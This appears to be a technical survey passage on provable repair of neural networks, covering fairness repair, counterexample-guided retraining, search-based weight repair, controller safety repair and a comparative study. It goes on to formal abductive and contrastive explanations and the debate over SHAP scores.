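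Specifications can also concern how the output changes with the inputs. Monotonicity in x2, for instance, means that the slope of y in the direction of x2 is never negative. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, introduce ProGrad, which edits a network so that its slopes provably satisfy such conditions. In their experiments on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the conditions concern scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output, so they don't guarantee that the generated text is correct.

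### Repairing unfair decisions

Repair can also target the fairness property defined earlier, known as individual fairness. For a person x, let S(x) contain every variant of x with other values for the protected inputs. The requirement is

f(x′) ≥ 0 for all x′ in S(x), or f(x′) < 0 for all x′ in S(x)

The fairness requirement is that all variants of a person get the same decision, but it does not specify which decision is right. Plain linear programming cannot express this requirement, because the variants may either all get one decision or all get the other. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, handle this choice with one binary variable per person, as in the exact encodings that verifiers use.

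A simple correction to the small network can move the unfairness to other people instead of removing it. As before, let x1 be the protected input, so that (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.2) get different decisions. Raising the output bias from −0.25 to −0.19 makes the network accept everyone with x2 = 0.2. But people with x2 = 0.1, who were all rejected before, now get different decisions, because y is −0.09 for x1 = 0 and 0.01 for x1 = 1.

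ProF, the tool of Ma and colleagues, therefore starts with the earlier layers:

1. For each person in a repair set, it computes guaranteed limits on the values in the last hidden layer over all variants of that person. It then trains the earlier layers to bring these limits closer together, while a second loss on some training examples preserves accuracy.
2. It computes more precise linear bounds and looks for the smallest change to the last layer that makes every person in the repair set provably safe from unequal treatment. Multipliers again replace a list of corners.

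The training in the first step guarantees nothing, so the proof comes entirely from the second step. The number of switches depends on the number of people, not on the size of the network, but the problem can still take exponential time in the worst case. ProF computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library whose error with average pooling caused two verifiers to produce false proofs. Ma and colleagues also checked the repaired networks separately, trying all variants where possible and using an exact solver otherwise. They found no unequal treatment in the repair sets.

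They used four data sets, on income, credit, bank marketing and criminal reoffending, with 100 people in each repair set. A repair took 18 seconds on average. Across nine combinations of data set and protected input, the average share of people in the full data who could get a different decision fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, and average accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points. The best of three other methods, none of which gives a guarantee, reduced the share to 3.02%. In the hardest case, predictions of reoffending with age as the protected input, the share fell from 44.86% to 0.49% and accuracy from 73.85% to 70.28%.

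The proof covers only the 100 people and their variants. For everyone else, the low rates are measurements. Giving the network the same fixed value for the protected input for every applicant would be a much simpler repair and would cover everybody. With x1 fixed at 1, the small network computes 2·x2 − 0.25, and x1 can no longer influence its decision. Ma and colleagues did not include this repair in their comparison, so it is unclear whether ProF preserves more accuracy than it would.

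ProF has a clearer advantage under a broader definition of fairness, which also allows small differences in other inputs. In one version, two people count as similar if their weekly working hours differ by at most one, regardless of their protected inputs. Holding the protected inputs constant is not enough, because a one-hour difference may still change the decision. ProF again removed all unequal treatment in the repair sets, and it reduced the average share of unequal treatment in the full data from 6.68% to 0.52%. But no definition of this kind prevents a network from relying on an unprotected input, such as occupation, that is closely linked to a protected one.

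## What do repairs break, and how do the methods compare?

PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE compute a repair together with its proof. Engineers more often retrain a faulty network or search for better weights, and check the result afterwards. With either approach, correcting one decision can make others wrong.

### Verify, retrain, repeat

Retraining alone gives no guarantee, but a verifier can supply one. Counterexample-guided repair combines the two in a loop:

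1. Run the verifier. If it proves the specification, stop.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample it found to a list.
3. Retrain the network until it meets the specification at every input on the list, then return to step 1.

In the third step, the tool SpecRepair adds a penalty to the training loss for each listed input that still violates the specification. Suppose the small network must again output at least 0.05 at every input within 0.4 of (1, 0.5). At (1, 0.1) it outputs −0.05, which is 0.1 too low. The penalty pushes training to raise this output, while the ordinary loss preserves accuracy on other examples. If the loop stops, the verifier has proved the specification for the whole region. But retraining may create a new counterexample for each one it removes, so the loop might never stop.

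In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) investigated when the repair loop is guaranteed to stop. This depends partly on which counterexample the verifier returns. Suppose each round makes the smallest change to the small network's output bias that corrects all listed inputs. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, which has x2 = 0.1, the bias rises by 0.1 and the loop ends after one round.

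Most verifiers return the first counterexample they find. This could be (1, 0.14), where y = 0.03 and raising the bias by 0.02 is enough. Later counterexamples could have x2 = 0.13, 0.125, 0.1225 and so on, each halving the distance to 0.12. The total increase then approaches 0.06 but never reaches 0.1, so the loop runs forever. Boetius and colleagues prove that this can happen even for a linear model with a single parameter.

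| Model | Inputs in the specification | Counterexample returned | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polytope | Worst | Always |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | Box | Worst | Always |
| Neural network | Bounded region | Worst | Open question in 2023 |
| Neural network | Unbounded region | Worst | Not always |
| Any of these | Any | Arbitrary | Not always |

The two positive results hold because a region has only finitely many corners, and the worst counterexample is always at one of them, or the verifier can choose a worst counterexample that is. In a neural network, the worst counterexample may lie anywhere inside the region and may move whenever the weights change. The open question is the most important in practice because the ACAS Xu rules and local robustness both concern bounded regions.

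When Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for handwritten digits, ACAS Xu and two other tasks, the theoretical weakness of arbitrary counterexamples caused no visible trouble. Using the worst counterexample often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding it took so long that a simpler verifier, which returns any counterexample, was usually faster on the digit and ACAS Xu networks. On the digit network, an attack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the simpler verifier, so it makes sense to run the attack until it finds no more and only then run the verifier.

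A repair may exist even when the loop fails to find one. In an experiment on linear models that predict where a database stores its records, SpecRepair succeeded for 58% of the models under the stricter of two error limits. For models this simple, the entire repair problem can be written as conditions at the corners and given to a solver that finds a repair whenever one exists. The solver succeeded for 72%, so the loop had missed about a fifth of the models that could meet the limit.

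### Searching for better weights

Search-based repair borrows from automatic program repair, which looks for the code most closely linked to a failure and tries out changes there. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, apply this idea to neural networks. Their tool takes a set of inputs that the network gets wrong and a set that it gets right:

1. For each weight, calculate how strongly the loss responds to it and how much it influences the output, and compare these values between the two sets.
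2. Keep the weights that no other weight beats on both counts, usually fewer than 30.
3. Start with 100 candidate lists of new values for these weights. In each round, form new candidates by adding a multiple of the difference between two lists to a third, and keep those that score at least as well as the ones they replace.

The score is roughly

(correct decisions preserved) + α × (errors corrected)

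with partial credit for errors that have become less severe. By default α is 10, so correcting one error can outweigh breaking several correct decisions.

*NeuRecover* (2022) instead uses particle swarm optimisation, in which 200 candidate sets of weights each move towards the best values found so far. It also uses versions of the network saved during training to find inputs that the network once classified correctly and later got wrong. It selects weights linked to these inputs but not to inputs whose classification improved.

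Neither search gives a proof. Either may leave some of the listed errors uncorrected, and neither can show that no better repair exists. The score also doesn't measure how the network behaves on inputs outside the lists. One could run a verifier on the result, but the guarantee would then come from the verifier.

Sohn and colleagues report that Arachne's repairs also corrected 61.3% of errors of the same kind on unseen inputs, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, a method that adjusts the weights using networks trained on parts of the data. But they adapted Apricot to correct specific errors and cut its additional training from 20 passes through the data to five, so the comparison may understate what Apricot can do.

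Comparisons by the developers of a new tool often have this problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* that their search reduced the success of adversarial attacks by 95% or more on two image networks and lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while APRNN lowered accuracy by up to 34%. They generated the adversarial examples with a simple one-step attack, apparently on the original networks, and used some for the repair and the rest for the test. A new attack on the repaired network might still succeed, whereas APRNN's guarantee holds for every input in its specification, whichever attack produced it.

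### Sixteen methods on five networks

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more neutral comparison. It cites an interview study which found that industry had not adopted such methods, because practitioners distrusted the published results and feared that repairs would damage other properties, such as robustness and fairness. They distrusted the results because researchers had used different data and sometimes repaired networks with test data.

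You et al. found 36 methods and excluded 20, nearly all because the code was unavailable or they could not reproduce or adapt the method. They tested the other 16 on five image classifiers, from a small network that classifies digits to DenseNet121, which has 249 layers and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Methods that needed extra images got them from a separate repair set. The researchers used validation images to choose the best version of each repaired network and test images to measure it, and they ran each experiment three times.

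The table shows averages for three groups of methods. The first group retrains, fine-tunes or otherwise adjusts the whole network. The second, which includes REASSURE, changes or extends particular layers. The third, which includes Arachne and NeuRecover, changes selected neurons or weights.

| What the method changes | Methods | Share of errors corrected | Share of all test inputs newly wrong | Relative change in accuracy |
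|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 6 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 2 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons | 8 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

The columns for corrected and new errors give percentages of different totals. If a network is 90% accurate, correcting 14.82% of its errors improves only about 1.5% of all its decisions. Accuracy can also stay stable while many individual decisions change. Editable Training, one of the retraining methods, left the accuracy of a ResNet18 network almost unchanged, at 65.5%. But 12.45% of all test images went from right to wrong, so nearly as many must have gone from wrong to right. A doctor or driver who had learned where the old network fails would have to learn this again for the new one.

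Large networks were harder to repair. Apricot corrected over 70% of the digit network's errors but only 2.6% of ResNet18's, and it lowered DenseNet121's accuracy by more than 10%. Apricot also took 227 hours on one network for small photographs. Arachne corrected 0.34% of DenseNet121's errors. Of 63 combinations of method and network, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and 10 of those used methods that change the whole network.

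Repairs improved robustness and fairness in some cases and worsened them in others. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to typical failures, raised ResNet18's accuracy by about 5% but made every network it repaired easier to attack. On a face classifier, another method reduced a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by a third, while a verification-based method increased it by 44%. You et al. found no method that was among the best on every measure.

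REASSURE worked on only two of the five networks because it needs at least three fully connected layers in a row. After it repaired the digit network, attacks succeeded about a tenth more often. The steep slopes at the edges of its patches could explain the increase, but the study did not test this.

In another experiment, combining the outputs of the original and repaired networks reduced some of the damage. This would be a poor choice for a provable repair, because the original network violates the specification and the combination may too.

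The study counted wrong labels on images rather than violations of a rule, and it did not test PRDNN, APRNN or SpecRepair. It therefore provides good evidence that retraining is the better way to correct many ordinary errors, but little evidence about how to make a network satisfy a rule without exception.

### Fujitsu's car images

Customers used to conventional software expect a fix not to break anything else. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) describe how Fujitsu tried to meet this expectation. A regression is a decision that was right before an update and wrong after it. The weaker of two requirements is that overall accuracy must not fall, and the stronger is that no correctly classified image of the kind under repair may become misclassified.

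The network, intended for security applications, sorted pictures of cars into seven classes. It had 27 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Fujitsu had collected 10,186 images for training, repair and testing. The team wanted to improve the network on pictures of partly hidden cars and pictures of cars seen from the front or back. Both kinds of picture could belong to any of the seven classes. In a third experiment, front and back views were rare during training and became common later, as might happen when a camera moves to a new site.

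Nobody had saved the versions of the network from its training, so the team used NeuRecoverLite, a variant of NeuRecover that does without them. It also changed the objective of the search to

(share of listed errors corrected) + α × (share of sampled correct decisions preserved) + terms for the loss

The loss terms are meant to reward lower losses, but the formula as printed would reward higher ones. Another option sets the score to zero if any sampled decision becomes wrong. The team tried 66 settings by hand and ran each ten times.

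| Repair target | α | Zero score after any regression | Weights changed | Accuracy preserved | No regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | 6 | No | 309 | Yes | No |
| Front and back views | 6 | No | 282 | Yes | Yes |
| Front and back views, after the shift | 8 | Yes | 32 | Yes | Yes |

The table shows the settings with the fewest regressions. Overall accuracy improved only slightly in the second row and even less in the third. Nakagawa and colleagues apparently chose these settings using results on the test images, so regressions might still appear on new images.

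A larger α led to fewer regressions but also fewer repairs. Surprisingly, doubling the number of sampled correct decisions from 500 to 1,000 increased the regressions, because the formula divides α by that number. With α = 6, one regression lowers the score by 6/500 = 0.012 when 500 decisions are sampled, but by only 0.006 when 1,000 are. If the list contains 100 errors, correcting one raises the score by 0.01. Ignoring the loss terms, the search would therefore reject a repair that breaks one decision for each one it corrects with 500 sampled decisions, but accept it with 1,000.

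When the team demanded no regressions on either the training or the test images, the search corrected at most one error and sometimes hardly changed the weights, since the unchanged network already meets this demand. The search also tended to correct the easy errors, regardless of their importance. Errors on partly hidden cars were harder to repair than errors on front and back views, probably because a car can be partly hidden in many ways.

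Provable point repair could also express Fujitsu's requirement. The user would list the images that must stay correct and those that must become correct, and a linear programming solver would either find a change to the chosen layer that meets all these conditions or prove that none exists. The team did not try this, and it would not rule out regressions on new images, which Nakagawa and colleagues consider inherently hard to prevent.

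### Repairing a controller before it is too late

A controller's mistake may cause harm only many steps later. Suppose a car is closing in on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second each second. It needs 10 metres to match the other vehicle's speed. If the gap shrinks to 8 metres before it brakes, no action can prevent a collision, so a repair has to make the car brake earlier.

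Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, which repairs a controller together with a mathematical model of the machine. It requires a controller that divides the possible states into finitely many cells and uses one fixed action in each. The procedure works as follows:

1. Starting from all permitted initial states, compute boxes that are certain to contain every state the machine can reach after one step, two steps and so on.
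2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, look for another action there. Every box that could follow must also have a safe action, for as many steps as necessary.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an earlier change.
4. Choose one action per cell so that all the required changes fit together, staying close to the original controller.
5. Repeat the forward calculation from the first step that the changes affect.

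If the procedure succeeds, no trajectory of the modelled machine reaches an unsafe state within the number of steps checked. If the reachable boxes stop growing, the guarantee holds for all time. Kresse and colleagues also prove that the procedure always terminates, unlike loops that depend on fine-tuning. It may end with "unknown", but it finds a repair whenever the computed boxes allow one, provided it can try every action and its solver has enough time.

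ReachECO was tested on controllers made of learned logic circuits, so the repair is a small additional circuit. In a cruise-control task, it repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. Given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, ReachECO took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the controller's behaviour on average. Alternating between verification and fine-tuning also led to a proof of safety, but took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the behaviour. Without this set of states, and with full braking as the only alternative action, ReachECO took 19 seconds. Under the same conditions, every fine-tuned controller was unsafe in at least one simulation.

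In a second task, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller caused no collision in 1,000 simulated drives, but the verifier could not rule one out at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated drives almost never visited some of these cells. The danger there may have been real but rare, or it may have existed only because the computed boxes were larger than necessary. A repair can therefore alter harmless behaviour just to make a proof possible.

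The guarantee depends on the model of the machine and on the formulas that bound its movements. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they derived some of these formulas with the help of generative AI and then reviewed them. All the test systems have few state variables. The search takes a lot of computation when a safe alternative has to begin many steps before the danger.

### When retraining is the better choice

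Whether a repair should affect other inputs depends on the fault. If a network fails on partly hidden cars, the user wants it to improve on thousands of unlisted pictures. A local patch like REASSURE's cannot provide that improvement. PRDNN's repair for foggy digits carried over to unlisted images, but less well than careful fine-tuning. Retraining is usually the better choice for faults that people can illustrate with many examples but cannot define.

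Retraining alone is a poor choice if a rule must hold without exception, as for an aircraft advisory. Engineers can still retrain first and then run a verifier. If only a few violations remain, a provable repair can remove them, and a test on separate data will show what the repair broke.

Search-based repair is most useful when engineers must fix a specific error urgently and collecting new training data would take too long. Sohn and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and they present their method as a complement to training. Engineers have to run the verifier again after every later update, whichever repair method they choose.

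## What is an explanation with a formal guarantee?

Verification and repair concern a network's behaviour on a whole set of inputs, whereas an explanation concerns a single decision and usually names the input features, such as income or age, that led to it. Popular explanation methods find these features by sampling. The tool Anchors, for instance, tests many variations of the input and proposes an if-then rule that fits the results, but the rule may be wrong for inputs that Anchors did not test.

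A formal explanation comes with a proof. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that receives four facts about a patient: sneezing, headache, weight and age. If the network diagnoses flu in every patient who sneezes and has a headache, whatever their weight and age, these two symptoms provably suffice for the diagnosis.

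### "Why?" and "why not?"

Let v be the input and d(v) the decision. An abductive explanation is a set X of features whose values in v guarantee the decision:

for all x: (x_i = v_i for every i in X) ⇒ d(x) = d(v)

It must also be minimal, which means that the guarantee fails if any feature is left out of X. An abductive explanation answers the question "why this decision?". A contrastive explanation answers "why not a different one?". It is a set Y of features that can change the decision if they alone vary:

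for some x: (x_i = v_i for every i outside Y) and d(x) ≠ d(v)

This set must be minimal too. Like any other specification, the first formula has a condition on the inputs and a condition on the output, so a verifier can check it. Other authors call abductive explanations "sufficient reasons" or "prime implicant explanations". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) mentions a controversy over whether the definition matches what logicians call abduction. The controversy does not affect the guarantee.

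Suppose a lender approves a loan if "a and (b or c)" holds, where a means the applicant has a steady income, b means she owns a home and c means she has a guarantor. All three are true for one applicant, so the lender approves her loan. The values of a and b guarantee approval whether or not she has a guarantor, and the values of a and c guarantee it whether or not she owns a home. No single feature is enough, and neither are b and c together, because she might not have a steady income. The abductive explanations are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}.

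Losing the income (a) alone would change the decision. Losing both the home (b) and the guarantor (c) would also change it, but losing only one of them would not. The contrastive explanations are therefore {a} and {b, c}.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range, and ask a verifier whether the decision can now change.
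3. If it can, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

With the loan rule and the order a, b, c, the algorithm first tries freeing a. The rule fails if a is false, so a stays fixed. The rule still holds when b is freed, because a and c are still true. Freeing c as well would let b and c both be false, so c stays fixed, and the result is {a, c}. If c comes before b, the result is {a, b}.

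The algorithm needs only one pass over the features, with one query for each. If freeing a feature could change the decision, it still could after the algorithm frees other features, because every input that was possible before is still possible.

Each query is a robustness query on the freed features. It differs from an ordinary local robustness query only in the shape of the box of allowed inputs, which has zero length along each fixed feature and covers the full range of each freed one. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also limits the freed features to a distance ε from v, so that existing robustness tools can answer the queries directly. The explanation then holds only within that distance.

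The guarantee depends on the choice of tool. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm can keep the feature fixed. The resulting set still suffices for the decision, but it may contain a superfluous feature. Using an attack instead of a verifier is riskier because, if the attack misses a counterexample, the algorithm frees a feature that the decision depends on and the result is no longer a valid explanation.

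### Each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one element from each of them. A set that hits both contrastive explanations of the loan decision, {a} and {b, c}, must contain a and at least one of b and c. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}, which are exactly the abductive explanations. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {a, b} and {a, c} are {a} and {b, c}, because a is in both sets and a hitting set without a must contain both b and c. These are exactly the contrastive explanations.

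This holds for every decision. If the fixed features include none of the features in some contrastive explanation, all its features are free and can change the decision, so the fixed features do not suffice. If the fixed features include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, no contrastive explanation is entirely free, so the free features cannot change the decision. The same argument works with the roles exchanged. Létoffé and colleagues trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s.

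The number of abductive explanations can differ greatly from the number of contrastive ones. If a rule requires 20 conditions of the form "p or q", each with its own two features, and all 40 features are true, there are 20 contrastive explanations, one for each condition. An abductive explanation contains one feature from each condition, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) abductive explanations.

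### Minimal does not mean smallest

The deletion algorithm returns a set from which nothing can be removed, but a different set may be smaller. For example, with the rule "a or (b and c)" and all three again true, the algorithm may free a first. The decision stands because b and c are true, but the algorithm then has to keep both. The result, {b, c}, is minimal, although {a} alone also guarantees the decision.

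Duality offers a way to find the smallest explanation:

1. Propose a smallest set that hits all contrastive explanations found so far. At the start there are none, so the proposal is the empty set.
2. Ask the verifier whether fixing the proposed features guarantees the decision. If so, this is a smallest abductive explanation.
3. Otherwise, reduce the features that changed in the counterexample to a contrastive explanation, add it to the list and return to step 1.

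For this rule, the first counterexample might make a and b false, which gives the set {a, b}. The next proposal could be {b}, which the verifier would reject with a counterexample in which a and c are false, giving {a, c}. The smallest set that hits both is {a}, and the verifier confirms it. In general, this method takes more queries than a single deletion pass, and finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard.

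### The small network and its gradient

Because x1 is smaller than x2 near the input (0.3, 0.5), the small network's output there is y = x1 + x2 − 0.25. At the input itself, y = 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the network accepts. A small increase in either input raises y by the same amount, so the gradient, which many explanation methods rely on, gives both inputs equal weight.

The deletion algorithm gives a different answer. With x2 fixed at 0.5 and x1 free between 0 and 2, the output is

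y = 0.5 + min(x1, 0.5) − 0.25 ≥ 0.25

so the network accepts for every x1. With x1 fixed at 0.3, however, it rejects whenever x2 is at most 0.125. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x2}, and {x2} is also the only contrastive one. The gradient only describes what happens near the input, whereas the explanation covers the full range. Lowering x1 to 0 costs 0.3, which is not enough to change the decision. Lowering x2 to 0 costs 0.8, because x2 counts twice once it has fallen below x1.

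Proving that x1 is unnecessary requires a verifier with reasonably tight bounds. Interval bounds only show that y is at least 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.25 = −1.25, while linear relaxation gives the exact minimum of 0.25. Loose bounds can prove that a feature is unnecessary but never that it is needed. Gomes and colleagues try intervals first and call a mixed-integer solver if these are inconclusive.

The input (0.3, 0.1), where y = −0.05, is an adversarial example that changes only one feature. The features changed in any adversarial example include a contrastive explanation, so an attack that changes as few features as possible finds a smallest contrastive explanation. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) state this connection slightly too strongly in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. Their proposition is that a set of features can change the decision if and only if some adversarial example changes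 the same number of features. In the small network, an adversarial example can change x2 alone, but {x1} cannot change the decision even though it also contains one feature.

### Why a path in a decision tree says too much

A decision tree seems to explain itself, since the conditions on the path to a leaf guarantee the decision. But some of them may be unnecessary. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) used a tree with four yes/no inputs. With 1 for "yes", it works like this:

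- If x1 = 1, accept if x3 = 1 and reject if x3 = 0.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, accept.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, accept if x4 = 1 and reject if x4 = 0.

The input (0, 0, 1, 1) follows the path x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x4 = 1 to "accept". The condition on x2 is redundant, because with x1 = 0 and x4 = 1 the tree accepts for either value of x2. It appears on the path only because the tree tests x2 before x4. For some rules, every tree has paths with redundant conditions. For example, any tree for the rule "p or q" has to test one of the two first, say p. If p is false and q is true, the path contains both conditions, although q alone guarantees the decision.

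The path can also omit a feature that belongs to an explanation. In Marques-Silva's tree, {x3, x4} is a second abductive explanation, but x3 does not appear on the path.

Each leaf with a different decision from the input's gives a set of features, those whose conditions the input violates. The contrastive explanations are the sets that contain no other such set. The leaf for x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 gives {x1, x3}, and the leaf for x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x4 = 0 gives {x4}. The minimal hitting sets of these two sets are {x1, x4} and {x3, x4}, which are the two abductive explanations.

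### Trees, ensembles and networks

The cost of an explanation depends mainly on the cost of one deletion step.

| Model | One deletion step | Finding one explanation in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Go through the leaves | Fast |
| Monotone model | Run the model once | Fast |
| Random forest or boosted trees | NP-hard | Usually feasible |
| Neural network | NP-hard | Hard |

The last column follows Marques-Silva's account of progress up to 2022. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, formal explanations were then feasible only for networks with a few tens of ReLUs. Faster algorithms have since raised this limit.

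Explanations of monotone models are easy to check because the worst case is known in advance. To check an acceptance, the verifier sets every freed feature to the value least favourable to acceptance and runs the model once. The small network is monotone in both inputs, so a single run at (0, 0.5) would have proved that x1 is unnecessary.

For other networks, explanation queries tend to be harder than ordinary robustness queries. An unrestricted query lets a freed pixel vary from black to white, which makes many more neurons unstable.

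Finding a smallest explanation is harder than finding a minimal one. The task is to decide whether there is a set of at most k features such that all inputs that agree with v on these features lead to the same decision. Like provable repair, this combines a search with a condition on all inputs. For a single tree, the contrastive explanations are quick to list, but finding a smallest explanation still requires finding the smallest set that contains at least one feature from each.

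### How Shapley values score features

Many users want a ranking of the features rather than a set. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known tool for this. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

In SHAP the features are the players. For a set S of features, let m(S) be the model's average output over all inputs that agree with v on S. Imagine that someone fixes the features one after another. Each feature is credited with the change in the average when it becomes fixed, and its score φ_i is the mean of these changes over all possible orders:

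φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [m(S with i) − m(S)]

where n is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in S.

With 1 for "approve", 0 for "reject" and all inputs equally likely, the average output is 3/8 before any feature is fixed. For the approved loan, the scores are 0.458 for a and 0.083 each for b and c, which together make up the difference between 3/8 and the loan's output of 1. The higher score for a is consistent with the abductive explanations, both of which contain a.

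### The case against SHAP scores

Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can contradict the logic of the decision. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By duality, the relevant features are also exactly those in some contrastive explanation. An irrelevant feature is therefore not in any minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, or in any minimal set whose values can be changed to alter it.

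Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with only two inputs. One version of their model has these outputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing x1 guarantees this output whatever x2 is, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 if nothing is fixed, 1 if x1 is fixed, 1.25 if x2 is fixed and 1 if both are. Fixing x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its score is 0. Fixing x2 first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its score is 0.25. The score of x2 comes entirely from the rows with x1 = 0, which do not affect the output as long as x1 stays at 1.

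An earlier example, in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), has four yes/no inputs. It works like an alarm that sounds if it is not muted and exactly one of three sensors is triggered. When it is not muted and no sensor is triggered, the alarm is silent. Muting it would not change that, so the mute switch is irrelevant. But in this case the switch's score is 0.172 and each sensor's score is −0.120, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute terms.

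To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang computed the exact scores for all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four inputs, at each of the 16 possible combinations of input values. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one combination. This happened in about 10% of individual decisions by their counts, and an irrelevant feature outranked all others in only about 0.16% of decisions. Trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions, so these figures do not measure how often SHAP misleads users. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for yes/no functions with any number of inputs.

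The misrankings in these examples occur even with exact scores. The SHAP tool only estimates those scores, and Marques-Silva and Huang report that in earlier experiments its estimates had little or no correlation with the exact values. Better estimates would remove that source of error but not the misrankings.

### What defenders can reply

Some objections concern the examples used. The first examples were all yes/no functions, and averaging class labels means little if the labels are just names. In response, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended the argument to other kinds of features and to more than two classes. The two-input model above avoids the problem of averaging labels because it outputs numbers.

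Another objection is that the absolute sizes of the scores should not be compared, because the mute switch's score is positive and the sensors' scores are negative. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the switch neither keeps the alarm silent nor could make it sound. They also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign, though this happened in only about 1% of decisions.

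Real inputs may not be equally likely. Other probabilities change the scores but do not remove the problem. If x1 and x2 are independent in the two-input model, x2 still outranks x1 whenever x2 = 0 has a probability above one quarter and x1 = 0 is possible.

A more fundamental reply is that the scores measure how each feature moves the output away from its average, not which features guarantee the decision. For the small network at (0.3, 0.5), the average output is 0.667 if inputs are spread evenly over their ranges. The scores for the output y are −0.15 for x1 and 0.03 for x2, so the irrelevant feature, x1, again ranks first. Its score is still informative, because x1 is unusually low and does pull the output below average. When the scores are computed for the decision instead, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", x1 gets 0.002 and x2 gets 0.127. Part of the apparent conflict therefore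 disappears when both methods explain the same thing. It remains in the two-input model, because fixing x1 there determines the output itself.

The critics' best evidence is how people have justified the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which says that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. The mathematical axiom behind this is narrower and gives 0 to a feature that never changes the average, whichever other features are fixed. In the two-input model, fixing x2 changes the average as long as x1 is free, so x2 can get a nonzero score without violating the axiom, even though it cannot influence the output while x1 stays at 1. A user who reads "no influence on the prediction" in the ordinary sense would be misled. The critics are right for anyone who wants to know what a particular decision depends on, but "refutation"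 is too strong a word because the scores still correctly describe differences from the average.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) had already reached a more moderate conclusion, advising against the scores except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The newsletter article *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends using imperfect methods, including SHAP. It accepts many criticisms of them as guidance for research but rejects "explainability perfectionism", its term for the view that nobody should rely on a method until its target is perfectly defined. This position is reasonable for exploring a model, but less so for justifying a decision to the person it affects.

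### A corrected score and its price

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Shapley values but replace the average m(S), which they blame for the problem, with a function that is 1 if fixing S guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when fixing it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, much as a voter has power when her vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-input model, x1 now gets 1 and x2 gets 0. In the alarm example, each sensor gets 1/3 and the mute switch gets 0.

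The corrected score is zero for exactly the irrelevant features, so computing it also reveals which features are relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a score in general unless P equals NP.

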